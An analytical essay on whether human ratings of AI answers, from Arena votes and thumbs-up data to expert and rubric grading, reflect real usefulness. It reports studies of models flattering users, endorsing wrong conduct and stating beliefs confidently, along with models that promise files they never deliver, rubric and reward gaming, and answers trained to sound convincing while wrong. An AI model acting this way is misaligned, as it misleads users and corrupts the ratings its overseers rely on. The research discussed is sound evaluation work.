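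These changes fit what users had been saying about Claude, which is some evidence that the correction works. But the correction can also remove credit for real quality. Suppose γ is 0.5, and one model writes 600 words where its rival writes 400. The correction takes about 17 points from the longer model's lead, whether the extra 200 words are padding or a step that the user needed. The researchers give the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

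Votes alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content, because the longer answers also differ in content. A better test would randomly show some voters a padded version of an answer and others the original. The researchers said they hoped to run such trials. They would still have to decide what counts as style, since clear headings can help readers find what they need.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the style correction to emojis and emotional tone. Arena acknowledged the same problem with this extension, because positive answers might also be better. In August 2025, it left the correction off its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected those votes differently. The size of the effect depends on the task, so a model's corrected score isn't a pure measure of substance.

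### How many votes a small gap needs

Style and random error both matter most when models are otherwise close. With a 10-point lead, a model's win rate is only 1.4 percentage points above 50%. The margin of error, about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) for *n* decisive votes, shrinks to 1.4 percentage points at roughly 4,600 votes. Even then, a real 10-point lead would be statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,500 votes.

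| Lead in points | Win rate | Decisive votes before the margin of error equals the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 464,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 34 | 54.9% | 400 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

In Arena's November results for software and IT prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon led Argon by one point. Those results included more than 3 million votes, spread across hundreds of models. On the whole text leaderboard, 427 models make about 91,000 possible pairs, so each pair has only about 100 votes on average.

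Arena therefore relies heavily on models' results against common opponents. This is less efficient than comparing two models directly, and it assumes that people's requests stay the same. However, the share of non-English prompts rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that Arena retired early faced different requests from its successors. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, retiring one of four models halfway through such a change changed the ranking of the other three.

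*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows how fragile a close ranking can be by searching for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order. Among 57,477 Arena votes, removing two replaced the top model, and removing three changed the top five. In a smaller collection of about 3,350 comparisons, changing the top five required removing 110.

Two votes can matter this much only because the top two models were nearly tied. Both were preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so it makes sense that people liked them about equally. The search also picked the most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The result is a good reason not to announce a winner when the top models are this close, but it is not good evidence against the rest of the ranking.

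### Ties and easy prompts

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models and found no sign that voters were losing the ability to tell models apart. Ties stayed about as common between May 2023 and August 2024, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. If voters were losing that ability, ties should have become more common and the stronger model's share should have fallen. Only "both are bad" votes increased, by 1.7 percentage points a month. The same people became harsher over time, apparently because they had got used to better models.

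This supports the standard view, since people's preferences between two models stayed stable while their standards rose. But the study followed the same pairs throughout, so it doesn't show whether each new generation of leaders is harder to separate than the last. Ties are also becoming less useful here. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons, and it drops cases where the user skips the vote. Some users may skip because they see no difference.

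Many requests are too easy to reveal a difference between models. Chiang and colleagues had a language model judge GPT-4 against the much weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on movie recommendations. These figures are rough because there were so few prompts, but the pattern is plausible. If 60% of votes are on requests that both models handle equally well, and the better model wins 60% of the rest, it will win only 54% overall. Its overall rating lead will then be about 28 points, compared with 70 on the harder requests alone.

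Arena's remedy is to rank models separately on harder prompts. About a third of prompts count as hard, and a newer category, Arena Expert, keeps only the 5.5% that require the deepest and most specific reasoning. Arena reports that this separates models more sharply. But the expert category has only about one-eighteenth of the votes, which makes margins of error roughly four times as wide. Unless the gaps between the top models also grow about fourfold, their order will be less certain in the expert ranking than in the general one, though the expert ranking may measure something more useful.

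Choosing better judges could also help. The graduate students who fact-checked answers gave GPT-4 Turbo a lead that, converted to points, was about 30% to 80% larger than the voters gave it, depending on the student and the opponent. Chiang and colleagues think the voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But the students compared models that were far apart, which the public could already rank correctly. We can't tell from these results whether experts can consistently separate two current models that the public rates as equal, which is the crucial test.

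### What the ranking can still show

Defenders of the leaderboard can point out that most people don't need to know which model is first. A lead of 100 points shows up after about 50 decisive votes and is very unlikely to be due to chance after several thousand. Someone choosing between a current model and one from two years ago can safely rely on the ranking, at least for everyday requests.

The top of the ranking isn't completely saturated either. Between early September and late November, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each moved by only 2 or 3 points, while the top score rose from 1,507 to 1,527. By then, Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Fable 5 by 23 points, a gap that chance doesn't easily explain. Voting can evidently still identify a new leader, even though it can't reliably order the models behind it.

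A small gap is harder to interpret. In November, a cheaper model called MiMo-V2.6-Pro was 46 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, so it would win about 43% of their comparisons. We can't tell from the votes whether it is nearly as good for the things people ask, in which case many users should switch to it, or whether it makes more mistakes that voters don't notice.

To show that a leaderboard is saturated, a researcher therefore needs two models that are known to differ in quality. One could copy a leading model and change only one thing, adding a serious factual error to 10% of the copy's answers. If raters always notice the error, and otherwise choose at random, the original will win 55% of comparisons, a lead of about 35 points. If they notice it only a fifth of the time, the original will win 51%, a lead of about 7 points. It would take about 10,000 decisive votes to distinguish a 51% win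 rate from a tie, and far fewer to rule out 55%.

The researcher should give the same answers to experts with enough time to check them. If the experts easily identify the better version while the voters barely do, the leaderboard is saturated for that kind of error. On the November leaderboard, fewer than 35 points separated first place from fifteenth, and 7 points separated first from second.

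## Whether highly rated answers help people

In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were effectively tied on Arena's leaderboard, two points apart. But Fable 5 helped people much more in a pilot experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR randomly assigned each person one of the two models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

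Arena's voters weren't necessarily wrong, since they mostly judge everyday chat and METR used a single specialised task. But people who rate an answer straight away haven't yet run the code or sent the letter, so their rating is partly a forecast of how useful the answer will be. That forecast can be wrong even when all the raters agree.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Some faults are already in the text when people rate it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how well raters notice them. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of fault, such as factual errors, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests, in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

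Six of the ten faults lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material had much smaller effects. The other four faults each occurred in under 1% of the texts, so the study had little chance of detecting their influence.

In a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that made the models write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. They then checked 300 examples for each kind of fault themselves. Crowdworkers generally noticed too few factual errors, and they missed more when the writing was assertive. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts were often shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

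Assertiveness correlated with overall scores at 0.68, but the instructions changed the content as well as the tone, so the correlation doesn't show that confidence caused the high scores. The evidence on missed errors is stronger because the researchers and the crowdworkers judged the same texts. However, the researchers were testing their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased.

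The models in this study are more than three years old, and the raters only judged a text. Wen and colleagues later showed that training can make wrong answers more convincing. Newer studies have also examined what happens to the people who receive the answers.

### Flattering advice

In Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" community, people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models' responses endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

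The researchers then ran three experiments on the effects of such approval. In two, people imagined they had written one of four posts and read a reply that approved or disapproved. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an approving or disapproving model. The table gives the estimated effect of approval, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict |
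|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

People thought the approving replies were better, trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't significantly change its effect on their judgement.

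The difference in rated quality looks small but could matter in a ranking. The margin of error in the third experiment implies that people's quality scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random approving conversation would score higher than a random disapproving one about 59% of the time. By comparison, the first model on Arena would beat the fifteenth only 55% of the time. People who saw both replies side by side might choose differently, though, because the disapproving reply could alert them to something the approving one left out.

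Cheng and colleagues compared only approving and disapproving replies, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Disapproving replies may therefore have caused part of the effect by making people less sure of themselves. The researchers also measured intentions right after one conversation, so we don't know whether anyone later repaired a friendship.

It's also unclear who was right in the third experiment. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case the approving model gave them good advice and their being less willing to apologise did no harm. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because many outsiders had already judged the writer to be in the wrong, although Reddit users don't represent everyone.

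### Thumbs up, and regret

Anthropic has ratings from people who weren't taking part in an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe cases, those that could distort beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

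The researchers also analysed over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs up than average. In one typical pattern, the user kept asking whether their partner was manipulative, and Claude answered confidently after hearing only the user's side.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were again above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. Some users had sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say they regretted it.

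So at least some users rate an assistant badly once they know that its advice went wrong. But the ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified harm. They often recognised bad actions by the user's regret and false beliefs by grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and regretful users will give worse ratings than grateful ones. The comparison is also between different conversations, so it can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

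The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers of this kind, generated 32 answers to each, and used Anthropic's reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were harmful about as often as the answers in general, so the model didn't simply copy the users' preference, but it gave no real protection either. The developers had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the effect visible in the thumbs data.

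### Developers who felt faster

Software developers should be good judges of coding help, since they can see whether the code works. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had an average of five years' experience on the projects they worked on. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

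The table compares their expectations with the results. It also includes a later experiment by METR (2026), which started in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the first trial | 24% less | – |
| Developers' estimate after the first trial | 20% less | – |
| Measured in the first trial | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
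| Later experiment, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Later experiment, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. They knew their projects well and made this estimate after finishing the work, so neither inexperience nor judging too early explains the mistake.

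The first trial is weaker evidence about helpfulness ratings than people sometimes suggest, because the developers estimated AI's overall effect on their time and didn't rate individual answers. They might have judged each answer accurately and still failed to add up the time they spent writing requests and correcting the results. Some may also have valued AI because it made the work less tiring, which measuring their time wouldn't show.

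The slowdown finding is also out of date. METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 and that its later estimates of the speedup are too low. By then, more and more developers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

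This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three and doesn't affect the rest. AI saves 15% of the total time, but if the developer holds back those three tasks, it will appear to save nothing.

People may therefore now be right that AI helps them but wrong about how much. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked at some respondents' public output and suspects that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

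### When ratings point the right way

People are often right about whether an answer helped, particularly when they can see what is wrong with it. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and InstructGPT also made up information about half as often. Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked complex language, and the researchers' own checks showed that more complex texts contained fewer factual errors. The raters hadn't noticed the difference in accuracy, so their preference may have favored the more accurate texts only by luck.

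Experts have a better basis for judging answers. In *GDPval*, professionals compared AI-produced work with work by people in their own occupation. When they rejected an AI's work, it was usually because it hadn't fully followed the instructions. Some models promised a file and didn't provide it, or ignored the data they were supposed to use, and these faults would matter to a client. The experts also preferred the work of OpenAI's models more often when the models spent longer reasoning, as we would expect if the experts' preferences tracked quality.

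This is fairly good evidence that expert preferences contain information about usefulness, but it doesn't measure how much, because no one went on to use the work.

### Blind comparison by experts

GDPval is an attempt to replace quick ratings with careful ones. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts compared models' work with a human professional's without knowing who had produced which. In the original results from October 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

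Appearance still affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A client who only needed the right numbers might have preferred GPT-5. Extra instructions to check its work and page layouts raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. Better layouts help anyone who has to present the document, but a developer could also use them to raise the score without improving the analysis.

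The bigger practical problem is how much expert time the testing takes. Each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year. GDPval therefore also has an automatic grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Its developers don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

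Some researchers now use language models as judges. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of GDPval verdicts, slightly more often than the experts did. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

Developers have also begun training models for this kind of work. *WorkFactory* (2026) reports scores on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval judged by a language model. WorkPilot-27B, which was trained on artificial professional tasks, scored 1,612, while a Qwen model of the same size scored 975. That gap implies that WorkPilot-27B would win about 97.5% of comparisons between the two. Practice on professional tasks should produce better professional work, so much of the gain may be real. But human experts would need to compare the same documents, because the score alone isn't enough to tell better work from work that suits the judge.

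A win rate against human professionals will also saturate once models nearly always win. GDPval suggests replacing the professionals' work with a strong model's, which would keep the measure sensitive but no longer show whether the tested model's work is good enough for an employer.

Real jobs may still be harder than these tasks, which come with complete instructions and all the necessary files. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

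### Expert rubrics

With a rubric, experts do their work before grading begins. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer, and a language model checks whether each answer meets them. The same criteria can then be used to grade any number of assistants.

But the scores also depend on the grader. OpenAI used GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that replacing it with a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, raised the same assistant's score by 6.9 points out of 100 on the full test and by 11.6 on its hardest questions.

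On 29,511 judgements, the new grader scored 0.698 against physicians, using an F1 score averaged over "met" and "not met" verdicts. Physicians judged against each other scored 0.672, so the new grader wasn't obviously worse.

Two graders can be equally accurate and still give very different totals. Suppose an answer meets 50 of 100 criteria. A strict grader wrongly rejects 15 of those and wrongly accepts 5 others, for a total of 40. A lenient grader wrongly rejects 5 and wrongly accepts 15, for a total of 60. Both judge 80 criteria correctly. HealthBench scores from different graders therefore aren't comparable. A fixed correction wouldn't make them comparable, because the difference between the two real graders varied with the type of criterion.

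The physicians disagree with each other, which limits how much we can learn from any grader. Once a grader agrees with individual physicians as often as they agree with each other, a higher agreement score may only mean that the grader is closer to the majority view. An assistant trained on rubrics can also learn to include whatever sentences the criteria usually require. An answer that recommends seeing a doctor in its ninth paragraph may earn the points even if a frightened patient stops reading after the second.

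Using people as graders wouldn't fully solve this. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers texts that answered a different request. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. An answer to the wrong question is no more likely to contain either, so the workers' bad overall impression had apparently affected their judgments of specific flaws.

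### Asking people later

After withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The regretful users in Anthropic's data suggest this could help, because someone who has sent the message and lost a friend can judge the advice better than when they first read it.

The main problem with delayed ratings is that many people never find out that they acted on a false belief. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation. They would probably have given Claude a good rating a month later too. Delayed ratings also reflect luck, since someone who gets sound advice about a job interview can still be rejected.

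Ratings also depend on who responds. Suppose bad advice harmed 20% of a product's users, and the company asks everyone for a rating a month later. If only 10% of the harmed users reply, because most have stopped using the product, and 40% of the other users reply, harmed users will make up about 6% of the replies.

A company could measure how many people keep using the assistant instead of surveying them, but flattery can raise that number too. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received approval were more willing to come back, even though they were less willing to apologise. An assistant that makes people dependent on it would also do very well on this measure.

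### Measuring the result itself

Outcomes such as time saved or problems solved don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, but they are often harder to measure than they seem. Some developers in METR's later experiment said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in the code itself or in the amount of testing and documentation, so the recorded times weren't always for equivalent work. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

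A gain for one person can also be offset by extra work for others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers became more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code, wrote more comments on it and sent more of it back for changes. A developer could reasonably give the assistant five stars even though the reviewer's extra work used up part of the time saved.

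Training a model on any outcome can also teach it to improve that measure without helping people. A coding assistant rewarded for closing tasks quickly might leave out error handling, and the resulting failures would appear months later. Longer studies that also measure repairs and complaints would catch more of these problems, but the model tested may be obsolete by the time they finish.

Comparisons with unaided work are also becoming impractical because people don't want to give up their AI tools. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoids this problem by giving everyone a model and the same task. It can measure how much better one model is than the other, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

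### Three scores for the same answer

None of these studies collected an immediate rating, a later rating and a measured outcome for the same answers. A study with all three would need people with a real problem whose result can be checked, such as a wrong bill to dispute, a broken program to fix or an exam to pass. It would randomly assign each person one of two versions of the same model, one with additional training on immediate ratings.

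Each user would rate the answer after reading it and again a month later. Independent raters who didn't have the problem would score the same answer, and someone who didn't know which assistant had helped would check whether the bill was corrected or the program ran. If the additional training raised both of the user's ratings but not the share of problems solved, delayed ratings would be no safer than quick ones for that kind of problem. If it raised only the first rating, waiting a month would be enough to reveal the fault.

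The researchers should base their conclusion mainly on the difference between the two assistants. A correlation between individual ratings and outcomes would be harder to interpret, because both are noisy:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcomes)

If the true correlation between ratings and outcomes were 0.6, with reliabilities of 0.5 for ratings and 0.4 for outcomes, the observed correlation would be only 0.27. A critic might conclude that ratings are nearly useless when they are moderately informative. Having several people rate each answer would reduce this problem, but outcomes would still depend partly on luck.

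The study would also have to be large. It would need about 150 people per assistant to detect a difference in ratings as big as the one Cheng and colleagues found for people's own conflicts, and about 1,500 per assistant to detect a rise from 55% to 60% in the share of problems solved. Even then, the result would apply only to problems whose solution someone can check. To study decisions such as whether to leave a partner, researchers would first have to agree on what a good outcome is.
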